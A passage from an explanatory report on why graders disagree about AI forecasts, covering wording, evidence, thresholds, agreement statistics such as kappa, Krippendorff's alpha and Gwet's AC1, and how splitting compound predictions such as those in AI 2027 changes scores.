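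The forecast therefore failed if it was about code in general, which is probably how most listeners understood it. It probably also failed for merged code at Anthropic, although that verdict depends on an estimate outsiders could not check at the time. It comes close to true only for Anthropic's code with throwaway scripts included.

### Four causes of disagreement

Two graders can disagree because they interpret the words differently, believe different facts, set different thresholds for a vague term, or differ in how generously they treat the forecaster. Fixing one of these causes often doesn't fix the others.

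The reporters judged the forecast against everyone's code, while the Redwood researcher judged it against Anthropic's. Because they interpreted the words differently, they could have agreed about every fact and still given different reasons or verdicts, and more research would not have resolved the difference. The same is true of Newport and Willison on agents. The remedy is to define the terms in advance. For the code forecast, that means naming the company, the kind of code and the date.

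Amodei and Redwood also seem to have believed different facts. Redwood heard that an Anthropic employee had said at a conference that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, and considered this simply false. Definitions would have helped less here, because nobody had published a count. In NPR's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025), published that October, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, would not give a percentage and said that Anthropic was "still working on the science". Three months later, Cherny said the company-wide share was "pretty much 100%", while an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan it was 70% to 90%. To settle factual disagreements, graders need a source they both accept, with an explanation of how it counts. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish such a figure, and the June 2026 report largely provided it.

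The threshold in the original forecast caused little disagreement because 90% is exact. Amodei later told Benioff that the 90% figure held "on many teams", and "many" is vague. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reported this as "most teams", but Redwood believed that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. If 12 of 40 teams had reached it, "many" would be defensible and "most" would be wrong. Stating the threshold as a number avoids this ambiguity.

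Graders with very good evidence can still be unsure whether a written threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed how much Anthropic's models were speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a private version of the company's report and extensive unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

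Charity toward the forecaster is hardest to see, because a grader can apply it when choosing a definition or a threshold. Redwood gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by grading only Anthropic's code, and pointed out that he had said "may" about the twelve-month forecast. Futurism didn't give him the benefit of the doubt, and it also got his timetable wrong, calling 90% his "worst-case scenario" and claiming that he thought AI could write essentially all code in three months.

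Graders with a stake in the outcome may be lenient or strict without noticing. Amodei graded his own forecast, and Redwood noted that he had an incentive to suggest both that it was right and that AI was progressing quickly. Redwood's grader had a smaller stake, because he had expected the forecast to fail. He estimated that he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, which would mean he gave the actual outcome a little more than twice the probability that Amodei did. The remedy is to have people with nothing to gain apply a fixed rule for doubtful cases, such as Armstrong's ban on the benefit of the doubt. Where possible, they should not know who made the forecast.

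To find out why they disagree, two graders can each grade the forecast again using the other's definitions. If their verdicts then match, they disagreed about definitions. If not, they should compare their evidence and then their thresholds. Redwood did part of this by estimating Anthropic's share both with and without throwaway scripts. The two estimates suggest that much of its disagreement with Amodei was about which code to count.

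### Wordings that cause trouble

A forecast of a percentage is hard to grade if the forecaster does not state what it is a percentage of. The 90% forecast has this problem, and forecasts about newer measures can have it too. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anyone who forecasts that this figure will pass 50% should specify whether it is a share of hours, tasks or projects, and what counts as Claude leading the work.

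Words such as "most", "many" and "routinely" leave the threshold to the grader. Cherny told NPR that "most code is written by Claude Code", which would be true at 51% and at 95%. Nolan reports that Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months away from handling "most or all" of software engineering work from start to finish. A lenient grader could count that forecast as true if AI handled 60% of the tasks, while a strict one could require nearly all of them.

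The Davos forecast also has an unclear deadline. Six months ended in July 2026, and twelve months end in January 2027. In autumn 2026, one grader could have called the forecast late while another said it still had months to run. A range of dates can reasonably express uncertainty, but a grader needs to know either which date counts or how likely the forecaster thought each one was.

Forecasters often don't distinguish what AI can do from what people widely use it for. In the interview with Patel, Amodei expected models to be able to do "end-to-end coding" within one or two years. He also said that individual developers and young start-ups adopt a new tool many months before a large food company, where lawyers and security staff have to approve it first. "AI will do end-to-end coding by 2028" could therefore be true of what the best models can do but false of how most companies use them. Amodei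 treats capability and adoption as separate trends, and forecasters need to specify which one they are predicting.

Graders can also disagree about whether a model must succeed once or dependably. Anthropic's June 2026 report describes the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete on their own" and mentions 12-hour tasks for Claude Opus 4.6. According to a footnote, the underlying measure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A grader who read only the main text might mark a forecast of "reliable 12-hour tasks" true, while one who wanted a 95% success rate would mark it false.

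Graders can disagree about a forecast that combines several claims when only some of them come true. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei also forecast that within two, three or "maybe four" years, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and able to do anything a person can do on a computer, including tasks that take months. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent", which could apply to all of these claims together or to each one. If models make Nobel-level discoveries but cannot manage a month-long office project, one grader could call the forecast half right and another false.

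Finally, a forecaster may not name a source for the answer, or may predict something that only one company can measure. NPR quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying in April 2025 of one of the company's projects that in the next year "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI". Only Meta has the records needed to check this, and it would have to decide how to measure "development". Outsiders would have to accept its figure or give no verdict.

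How a question defines its terms can greatly affect a forecaster's probability. A 2026 forecasting contest on Metaculus included a question about whether an AI song would reach the top 20 before 2027. One reader, who had seen only the short title, asked what would count as an AI song. It might be a song by human composers with an AI singer, one with AI-drafted lyrics that people had edited and set to music, or one whose backing tracks a musician had picked from thousands of AI-generated loops. The reader's estimate ranged from 5% to 80% depending on the answer. If the question resolved as true, the 5% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.90 and the 80% forecast would get 0.04, even though the same person made both with the same knowledge of music. Another reader pointed out that the full resolution criteria were one click away.

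### Has an AI proved an open theorem?

These difficulties also arise in mathematics, even though a proof is either correct or not. One example is the forecast "an AI proves an open theorem". On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper on minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the smallest total length of links. Their method finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the paper that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Khanna, Putterman and Song said that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they themselves verified, simplified and clarified the work.

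"Open" is easy to grade here. "Theorem" is slightly harder because the paper's main result is an algorithm, but the claim that the algorithm is always correct and always this fast is a theorem. "Proves" is the hardest word to grade. A grader who thinks a proof belongs to whoever had the decisive ideas would mark the forecast true. Another might require the model to have produced a complete and correct proof. This grader would need to see the model's original output, because the authors simplified it for publication, and would mark the forecast true if they only shortened a sound argument but false if they had to fill a gap in it. A third grader might allow no human contribution, not even "minimal" intervention.

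The first and third graders disagree about what "proves" means, and more information about how the authors worked would not settle that. The second grader does need more information. Resolution criteria could satisfy all three by specifying what the model must produce and what people may change afterwards.

The spanning-tree paper has little effect on whether the forecast as a whole came true. In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both companies included computer-checkable versions, so the forecast is true on almost any reading. The paper's status would matter for a narrower question, such as how many open problems AI solved without human help in 2026.

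### A bet on image generation

People who bet on a forecast have a strong reason to agree on the wording first, but they can still disagree about the result. In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would soon learn to follow complicated instructions. At the time, the generators often put the right objects in the wrong places. Alexander describes the outcome in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).

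The terms were unusually clear. The two men wrote down five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025 they would give the prompts to the best model available and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". Because some models of the time would not generate images of people, robots could stand in for humans. If the two men disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would decide.

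In September 2022, a little over three months after making the bet, Alexander announced that he had won, citing pictures from Google's Imagen model. His readers objected that the images still had details wrong. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, then had his labellers examine the pictures, and they sided with the critics. Alexander agreed to wait until the original date. In 2025 he tried again with newer models, and Branwen ruled that he had won.

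Everyone in the 2022 argument could see the same pictures, and the criteria specified the prompts, the number of attempts and the pass mark, but not how exact a picture had to be. Even with the strict-sounding phrase "every particular", a grader still has to decide whether a blurred object near a raven's beak is a key in its mouth. Alexander, who stood to win, judged this more leniently than labellers with no money on the result. The wording did not prevent that disagreement, but the bet's fixed date and named judge were enough to settle it.

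## How is agreement between graders measured?

Two people can argue out a dispute over one forecast, as Alexander and his readers did, but if they grade a hundred forecasts they need a statistic that summarises how often they agree. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) cites a comparison of 43 such statistics for unordered categories alone. The best known can produce very different values for the same set of verdicts.

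### Percent agreement

Percent agreement is the share of forecasts on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose that two people grade two sets of 100 forecasts as true or false, with these results:

| Verdicts | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say true | 40 | 2 |
| Both say false | 40 | 88 |
| Only the first says true | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second says true | 10 | 5 |

The two graders agree on 80% of set A and 90% of set B, but the higher figure doesn't show that they grade set B more reliably, because each marked only seven of its 100 forecasts true. A third person who marked all 100 false without reading them would match either grader on 93, more often than the two careful graders match each other.

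Many lists of AI milestones resemble set B. If the milestones are ambitious or the deadlines are short, most will not have happened, and graders are likely to disagree mainly about the few borderline cases.

The "true" verdicts alone show this. In set B the two graders gave 14 of them in total, and only 4 matched the other grader's verdict (two forecasts, with two verdicts each). Agreement on "true" verdicts is therefore 4/14, or 0.29, compared with 0.80 in set A. Both graders would report that 7% of set B came true, even though they marked only two of the same forecasts true.

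### Cohen's kappa

Most other statistics correct for the agreement that graders would reach by luck. They have the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The statistics differ in how they calculate chance agreement. Nobody can observe it directly, as *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out, so each formula depends on a model of how graders would assign verdicts if nothing made them agree.

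In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a model in which each grader keeps their own proportion of "true" verdicts but assigns them without regard to the forecasts. If the first grader marks a share p₁ true and the second a share p₂, they agree by chance with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

In set A both shares are 0.5, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In set B both shares are 0.07. Two graders who each say "false" 93% of the time will usually agree by chance, so chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87 and kappa is only 0.23.

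Cohen's kappa suits two graders who have both graded every forecast using unordered verdicts. However, it can be higher when one grader is consistently more lenient than when the same number of disagreements go in both directions. Suppose two graders agree that 10 of 100 forecasts are true and 50 are false, and disagree about the other 40. If the disagreements split evenly, each grader marks 30 forecasts true and kappa is 0.05. If one grader marks all 40 disputed forecasts true, kappa rises to 0.20, even though that grader reports a success rate of 50% and the other reports 10%.

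Hayes and Krippendorff reject kappa as a measure of reliability partly for this reason. The objection is serious for forecasts because consistent leniency changes a forecaster's score much more than scattered disagreements that partly cancel out.

### Fleiss' kappa

The statistician Joseph Fleiss published a version for more than two graders in 1971. It counts the pairs of graders who agree on each forecast. If five graders split four to one, 6 of the 10 possible pairs agree, so the forecast contributes 0.60. In general, if r people grade a forecast and r_q of them choose verdict q, the share of agreeing pairs is

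Σ r_q(r_q − 1) / (r(r − 1)),

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. Averaging this share over all forecasts gives the observed agreement. Chance agreement is Σ π_q², where π_q is the share of all verdicts, from all graders together, that fall in category q.

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, an older statistic that also pools the graders' verdicts. Pooling keeps the score from rising when one grader is consistently more lenient than the other. In the example with 40 disagreements, Fleiss' kappa is 0.05 whether or not they all go the same way. For sets A and B, it equals Cohen's kappa because the two graders marked equal numbers of forecasts true.

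Fleiss' kappa suits panels where the same number of people grade every forecast. Volunteer projects such as Armstrong's rarely meet this condition, because some people grade only part of the list.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, a leading theorist of content analysis, designed a statistic that handles such gaps. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

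*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each label ten items 0 or 1. They disagree on four items, so observed disagreement is 0.400. Of their twenty labels, fourteen are 0 and six are 1. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the twenty, without replacement, differ, which is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400/0.442 = 0.095. Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the items, barely more than the 56% that random pairing would produce.

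For set A, alpha is 0.60. In set B, 14 of the 200 verdicts are "true", the expected disagreement is 0.131, and alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.131 = 0.24. Alpha differs slightly from Fleiss' kappa because Krippendorff draws the second verdict without putting the first one back, and the difference disappears in large samples.

Alpha works with any number of graders and can include forecasts that some of them skipped, as long as at least two gave a verdict. It can also account for how far apart two verdicts are, so it suits most forecast-grading projects. However, it falls as sharply as kappa when nearly all the verdicts are the same.

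### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet sees this fall as a defect. In AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of his textbook, he argues that Cohen's chance formula describes agreement only if the two graders' verdicts are independent. Competent graders' verdicts are not independent, because they both depend on what happened.

Gwet's alternative assumes that graders know the answer to most items and guess only on the hard ones. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, set out the derivation. A grader who guesses flips a fair coin, so when at least one of the two is guessing, they agree half the time. Nobody knows how often they guess. Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "true" verdicts. The approximation is 1 when half of all verdicts are "true" and close to 0 when nearly all are the same.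 Halving it gives a chance agreement of

2π(1 − π).

In set B, the formula implies that guessing affected 26% of the forecasts and produced agreement by chance on 13%, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) = 0.89. With more than two possible verdicts, chance agreement is Σ π_q(1 − π_q) divided by one less than the number of verdicts. AC1 is a reasonable choice when most items have an obvious answer and graders guess on the rest.

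| Statistic | Chance agreement in set B | Result for set A | Result for set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Not corrected | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "true" verdicts | Not corrected | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The four corrected statistics give almost the same value when true and false verdicts are about equally common. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters agree on 75 of 100 subjects. One rater puts 55 subjects in the first category and the other puts 40 there. Kappa is 0.51 and AC1 is 0.50.

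### Which statistic to trust when few forecasts came true

Statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. It can be extreme in small samples. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports that two raters agreed on 13 of 14 AI models on one attribute, but kappa was 0.00. Kappa is always zero when one rater gives the same verdict every time and the other does not, because observed agreement then equals chance agreement. On another attribute, the raters agreed on all 14 models, and the study again lists kappa as 0.00. Kappa is undefined when every verdict is identical, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

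Researchers who classify reports of AI harm have run into the same problem. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks harms through social media commentary, two people checked samples of an AI model's output and judged the great majority correct, but kappa fell to 0.000 in some subsets. The study reports percent agreement and AC1 alongside kappa.

Critics of kappa and alpha think such results show the statistics are wrong. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a 2013 study that Gwet co-wrote, covers diagnoses of personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of cases. The lowest kappa was 0.565. The lowest AC1 was 0.757, which the study describes as closer to what clinicians would expect from such high agreement.

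The most direct evidence on this side comes from an experiment by Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars online. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew which judgments were wrong. They arranged the bars so that people who guessed would almost always be choosing between the two longest. Guessing should then produce as many agreements on the right answer as on the wrong one. The researchers therefore estimated chance agreement as twice the number of agreements on the wrong answer, and defined true reliability as the agreement left after subtracting chance agreement.

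The study assembled 384 sessions of 100 pairs each from 9,950 pairs of judgments, varying the difficulty, the number of categories and how evenly the right answers were spread across them. In the most uneven sessions, where one answer was right 99 times out of 100, true reliability averaged 0.56, while percent agreement averaged 0.69, AC1 0.62 and alpha 0.045. Across all the sessions, percent agreement was the best predictor of true reliability. It explained 84% of the variance, while AC1 explained 72% and alpha and kappa 31% each.

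These results weigh against using alpha alone on uneven sets. But the raters were comparing bars, which have an exact length, and they made mistakes because they could not see the difference. When two graders interpret "routinely" differently, neither is guessing, and no answer key shows which of them is wrong. The experiment is therefore a better guide to factual errors than to disputes over wording. Zhao and colleagues also call for more experiments to test their findings.

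Defenders of kappa reply that agreement is less informative when one verdict dominates. Vach and Gerke construct a case equivalent to two graders each marking ten of 100 forecasts true, with no forecast marked true by both. This is the lowest agreement possible when each grader marks ten forecasts true, yet percent agreement is 80% and AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

Vach and Gerke also note that 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two independent raters will disagree, and they find it strange to subtract this from an agreement rate. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) cites a related defence by Kraemer and colleagues, who say that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when the items being judged are nearly all alike.

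The two sides are partly answering different questions. AC1 and percent agreement are about how often a second grader would give the same verdict on a forecast picked from the list, which in set B is nine times out of ten. Alpha and kappa are about whether the verdicts distinguish the forecasts that came true from those that didn't, and in set B they barely do. The 90% is somewhat reassuring for a reader who wants to know roughly what share of a pundit's forecasts failed. Someone comparing forecasters by which milestones they expected needs the kind of agreement that alpha and kappa measure, because the few forecasts that came true distinguish a good forecaster from a habitual sceptic.

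The best practice for a list of AI milestones is to publish the four counts along with percent agreement, alpha and agreement on "true" verdicts. Anyone who prefers AC1 can calculate it from the counts. Readers who saw only the 0.89 for set B would not know that the graders disagreed on 10 of the 12 forecasts that at least one of them judged true.

### Ordered scales

Many graders use more than two verdicts. On Armstrong's scale, "weakly true" is closer to "true" than to "false", but statistics for unordered categories count a mismatch with either one as complete disagreement.

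Alpha can give larger disagreements more weight. The interval version weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two verdicts. With verdicts numbered from 1 to 5, a split between "true" and "weakly true" counts as 1 and a split between "true" and "false" counts as 16. The ordinal version uses only the order of the verdicts. It measures the distance between two verdicts by how many of the graders' verdicts fall between them, so the steps need not be equal.

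How a measure weights disagreements can change the result considerably. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five people read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how strong the challenger appeared, from "sure loser" to "likely winner". Alpha was 0.48 when all disagreements counted equally and 0.76 in the ordinal version, because most were only one step apart. Researchers who prefer Gwet's approach can use AC2, his version of AC1 for ordered scales.

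Graders can reach a high ordinal alpha and still disagree in ways that affect a forecaster's score. If "true" and "weakly true" count as successes and "cannot decide" does not, a one-step disagreement between "weakly true" and "cannot decide" changes the success rate, but one between "true" and "weakly true" does not. Graders who plan to publish a success rate should also measure agreement after converting the verdicts to successes and failures.

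### "Cannot decide" and missing verdicts

Armstrong's instructions for the second round, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, numbered "cannot decide" as 3, between "weakly true" and "weakly false". This makes the verdicts easy to average, but averaging them counts "cannot decide" as half right. A grader may instead choose it because the evidence is missing, the wording has two plausible readings, or the statement does not seem to be a prediction at all.

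Treating "cannot decide" as a midpoint between "true" and "false" distorts the measure of agreement in two ways. A split between "true" and "cannot decide" gets a weight of 4, a quarter of the weight of a split between "true" and "false", although one of the graders has given no answer. And two graders who both choose "cannot decide" count as agreeing perfectly about how true the forecast is, although they agree only that they couldn't tell.

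One alternative is to treat "cannot decide" as a missing verdict, which alpha allows. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers judge twelve items and leave 7 of the 48 possible values blank. One item has only one value, which cannot be paired with another, so the calculation uses the remaining 40. But graders tend to leave the hardest forecasts blank, and excluding those makes agreement look better than it was.

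"Cannot decide" can be treated as missing data or as a separate, unordered verdict. Suppose two graders score 100 forecasts. They both say "true" on 30, both say "false" on 30, and split between true and false on 10. Neither can decide on another 10. On the last 20 only one grader can decide, saying "true" on 10 and "false" on 10. If "cannot decide" counts as missing, only the 70 forecasts that both graders decided are used, and Krippendorff's alpha is 0.72. If it counts as a verdict, all 100 are used and alpha is 0.53.

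The first figure measures how well the graders agree when they answer, and the second also covers whether they agree on which forecasts they can grade. A project should report both figures along with the number of "cannot decide" verdicts, and should separately record verdicts missing because a grader ran out of time.

### Confidence intervals

An agreement statistic from 100 forecasts only estimates how well the same graders would agree on similar forecasts. Alpha has no simple formula for its margin of error, so Hayes and Krippendorff recommend bootstrapping: drawing many random samples from the data with replacement and recalculating alpha for each.

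In their newspaper example, the estimate of alpha was 0.76, and 10,000 such samples gave a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They also count how often the recalculated alpha falls below a required minimum, which estimates the chance that true reliability is below that minimum. The chance was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and about 95% for a minimum of 0.80.

The confidence interval for alpha is much wider when few forecasts came true. A standard large-sample approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.76 for set A and −0.09 to 0.56 for set B. The second interval includes both zero and moderate reliability because the estimate depends on only 14 "true" verdicts. If one grader changed a single disputed verdict in set B from false to true, alpha would rise from 0.24 to 0.35, while AC1 would hardly change. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations in which AC1 often varied less from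 sample to sample than kappa did. That stability is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that AC1 measures the right thing.

The calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent. Armstrong's five unanimous statements about virtual reality and similar technology are closer to one observation than to five, so counting them separately would make the interval too narrow. Every bootstrap sample also uses the same graders, so the interval doesn't show how much the result would change with different graders.

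### How much agreement is enough?

The customary thresholds for alpha come from Krippendorff's work on content analysis. Researchers rely on data with an alpha of 0.800 or more, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard data below 0.667. They are supposed to set a stricter minimum when a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences. Hayes and Krippendorff add that better-than-chance agreement is far too low a standard, since the aim is to come close to perfect agreement.

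Many researchers describe kappa values with the labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", and above 0.80 are "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted the divisions were arbitrary. Vach and Gerke object strongly to using these labels for AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. On set B, the kappa value is "fair" and the AC1 value is "almost perfect".

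Other critics doubt that one threshold can suit every use. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) question the 0.8 cut-off in computational linguistics. They argue that researchers there use hand-coded data completely differently from the content analysts of the 1970s, who were correlating two variables. Artstein and Poesio write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL* that how much agreement a study needs depends on its purposes.

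This point applies to forecasts too. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether long-range technology forecasts mostly fail, and graders find that about a quarter came true. Moderate disagreement among the graders won't change the answer. But it could reverse a ranking of two pundits whose scores differ by a few points, or change who wins a bet.

The thresholds are also harder to meet when one verdict is much more common than the other. With equal numbers of true and false verdicts, two graders can disagree on 10 of 100 forecasts and still reach an alpha of 0.800. If 7% of the verdicts are "true", as in set B, they can disagree on only two. For the lower threshold of 0.667, the limits are 16 disagreements with equal numbers and four with 7%. A project whose forecasts mostly failed may miss 0.800 because of two or three hard cases, and publishing those cases is then more useful than applying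 the cut-off mechanically.

### Estimates for two earlier studies

No alpha was published with either Armstrong's grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 or the study of political forecasts by Lehner and colleagues, so the figures below are this report's own estimates from summary results.

The interval version of alpha is 1 minus a ratio, the variance of verdicts on the same statement divided by the variance of all the verdicts. Armstrong's 3,078 verdicts were about 12% "true", 12% "weakly true", 11% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 50% "false". Numbered from 1 to 5 in that order, they have a total variance of about 2.13.

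The standard deviation within a statement averaged 0.97. The average variance within statements must therefore be at least 0.97² = 0.94, because the average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. This means alpha is at most 1 − 0.94/2.13 = 0.56. Correcting for the limited number of graders, about 29 per statement, lowers the bound to 0.54, so alpha is at most about 0.55.

The true figure is probably lower, because the standard deviations ranged from 0 to 1.7. If they typically differed from their average by 0.4, alpha would be just under 0.5. The estimate assumes that each statement received about the same number of verdicts and that the points on the scale are equally spaced. It also treats "cannot decide" as the midpoint, which is hard to defend but is how Armstrong calculated the standard deviations. He published the individual verdicts, so anyone could replace this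 bound with an exact figure.

Alpha measures how interchangeable individual graders are. An alpha of 0.55 means that, by the customary standard, a single volunteer's verdicts on Kurzweil's predictions would have been too unreliable for even tentative conclusions. The average of 29 verdicts is much more reliable.

Lehner and colleagues' raters agreed 79% of the time when both gave a firm answer, and about 61% of the events with a final verdict were true. If the same proportion holds for the individual verdicts, chance agreement is 0.61² + 0.39² = 0.52, and alpha is about (0.79 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.56. This calculation treats the raters as interchangeable and ignores the small-sample correction. Alpha isn't very sensitive to the proportion of true verdicts, and stays between 0.50 and 0.58 for any proportion from 50% to 70%.

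The estimates for Lehner's study and the Kurzweil predictions are similar partly by coincidence, because the Kurzweil estimate comes from a five-point scale and Lehner's comes from firm true-or-false answers. Lehner's would probably be lower if the raters' less firm answers were counted as separate verdicts.

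## How does dividing a text into separate predictions change the grade?

Two graders who agree on every fact can still report different hit rates if they divide the text into predictions differently. A book or essay doesn't come with a list of predictions, so somebody has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Content analysts call this step unitizing, and they call each separately graded claim a unit. Agreement statistics assume that the graders worked from the same list of units.

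Kurzweil's description of 2009 includes the sentences "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" and "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." Armstrong listed them as two statements. One of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true, but complained in the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil* that the second was "only trivially true". Kurzweil therefore scored one out of two on the passage, but would have scored zero out of one if it had been graded as a single prediction.

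Other readers disagreed about how to count the pair. One argued that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so Kurzweil had made two claims and deserved credit for the true one. Another replied that saying intelligent roads are mainly for long journeys already implies that local roads are conventional, so the second sentence adds almost nothing. A third wanted to treat the pair as one prediction worth two points, with partial credit available, because it is more ambitious than either half.

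The best solution is probably to grade the second sentence only if the first comes true. If there are no intelligent roads anywhere, local roads must be conventional, so the second sentence cannot be wrong. It is a real prediction about how far intelligent roads have spread only if some exist.

### Compound predictions

Splitting predictions into parts tends to raise the hit rate if an unsplit prediction counts as true only when every part comes true. Suppose an essay contains 50 predictions with two parts each, and each part independently has a 70% chance of coming true. A grader who splits them will find about 70% of the 100 parts true, while a grader who keeps them whole will find about 49% of the 50 predictions true. If the two parts of each prediction always come true or fail together, both graders will get about 70%.

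In December 2024, The National Law Review published 65 expert predictions about AI and law for 2025. LabDerIA's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* (2026) describes how a Mexican university team graded them. The team split the predictions into 141 claims to check, an average of more than two per prediction. Splitting changes how much each expert counts toward the overall hit rate. If every claim has equal weight, an expert who put four claims into one prediction has four times as much influence as an expert who made only one claim.

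Some graders keep compound predictions whole and add a verdict for those that are partly true. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits get half credit. The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* includes one partial hit, a forecast that opposition to data centres in the US would become a campaign issue and affect the 2026 election results. The opposition did become a campaign issue. If all 13 partial hits had one true half and one false half, splitting them would give 46 true claims out of 82, or 56%. Half credit is therefore a fair substitute for splitting in such cases, but it doesn't show which half failed.

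Forecasters can also be unsure how to grade their own compound forecasts. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster graded their own prediction that AI would write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By then, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. The forecaster called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". With separate forecasts for finding the result and writing the paper, the forecaster could have given a clear verdict on the first.

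### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a fictional account of how AI could reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It mixes narrative with numerical predictions, so graders have much freedom to choose what to count.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) expresses each numerical result as a pace, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. Averaging by category gave 58–66% of the predicted pace, depending on the method. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

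The results differ because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute, the computing power used to develop and run AI, which had grown mostly on schedule. Suppose all seven compute predictions were exactly on pace (100%) and the other eight averaged 53%. The mean of the 15 is 75%. If compute is one of five equally weighted categories and the other four each average 53%, the mean is 62%.

The authors preferred the category figure because they thought compute mattered less to the pace of AI progress than its share of the list implied. They were most uncertain about how capable a given amount of compute would make AI. Their argument is reasonable, and the choice made their forecast look worse, so it doesn't seem self-serving. But another grader could reasonably give compute more weight, since companies can't train large models without it.

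Even a single prediction can get different grades depending on the baseline. METR measures AI coding ability by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the originally published graph, which contained an error. If time horizon were one of five equally weighted categories, the choice of baseline would change the average by nearly 8 percentage points.

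The higher figure is more useful for judging the model behind the forecast, but the lower one is fairer for judging the public forecast, because readers saw the graph and could not have known about the error. A scorecard should grade what the forecaster published and give the corrected version beside it.

The choice of starting score can affect the grade just as much. *AI 2027* forecast that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The forecasters later gave the starting score as 72% and the best result as 74.5%, only about a fifth of the predicted gain. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), an outside assessment from July, used a public leaderboard's starting score of 65% and found a score of 75%, half the predicted gain. A commenter pointed to results from models allowed several attempts in parallel, which had risen from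 70.3% to 80.2%, about two-thirds of the predicted gain. One of the forecasters added that "mid 2025" had meant the end of August, but admitted never having made that clear.

### Other gradings of the same scenario

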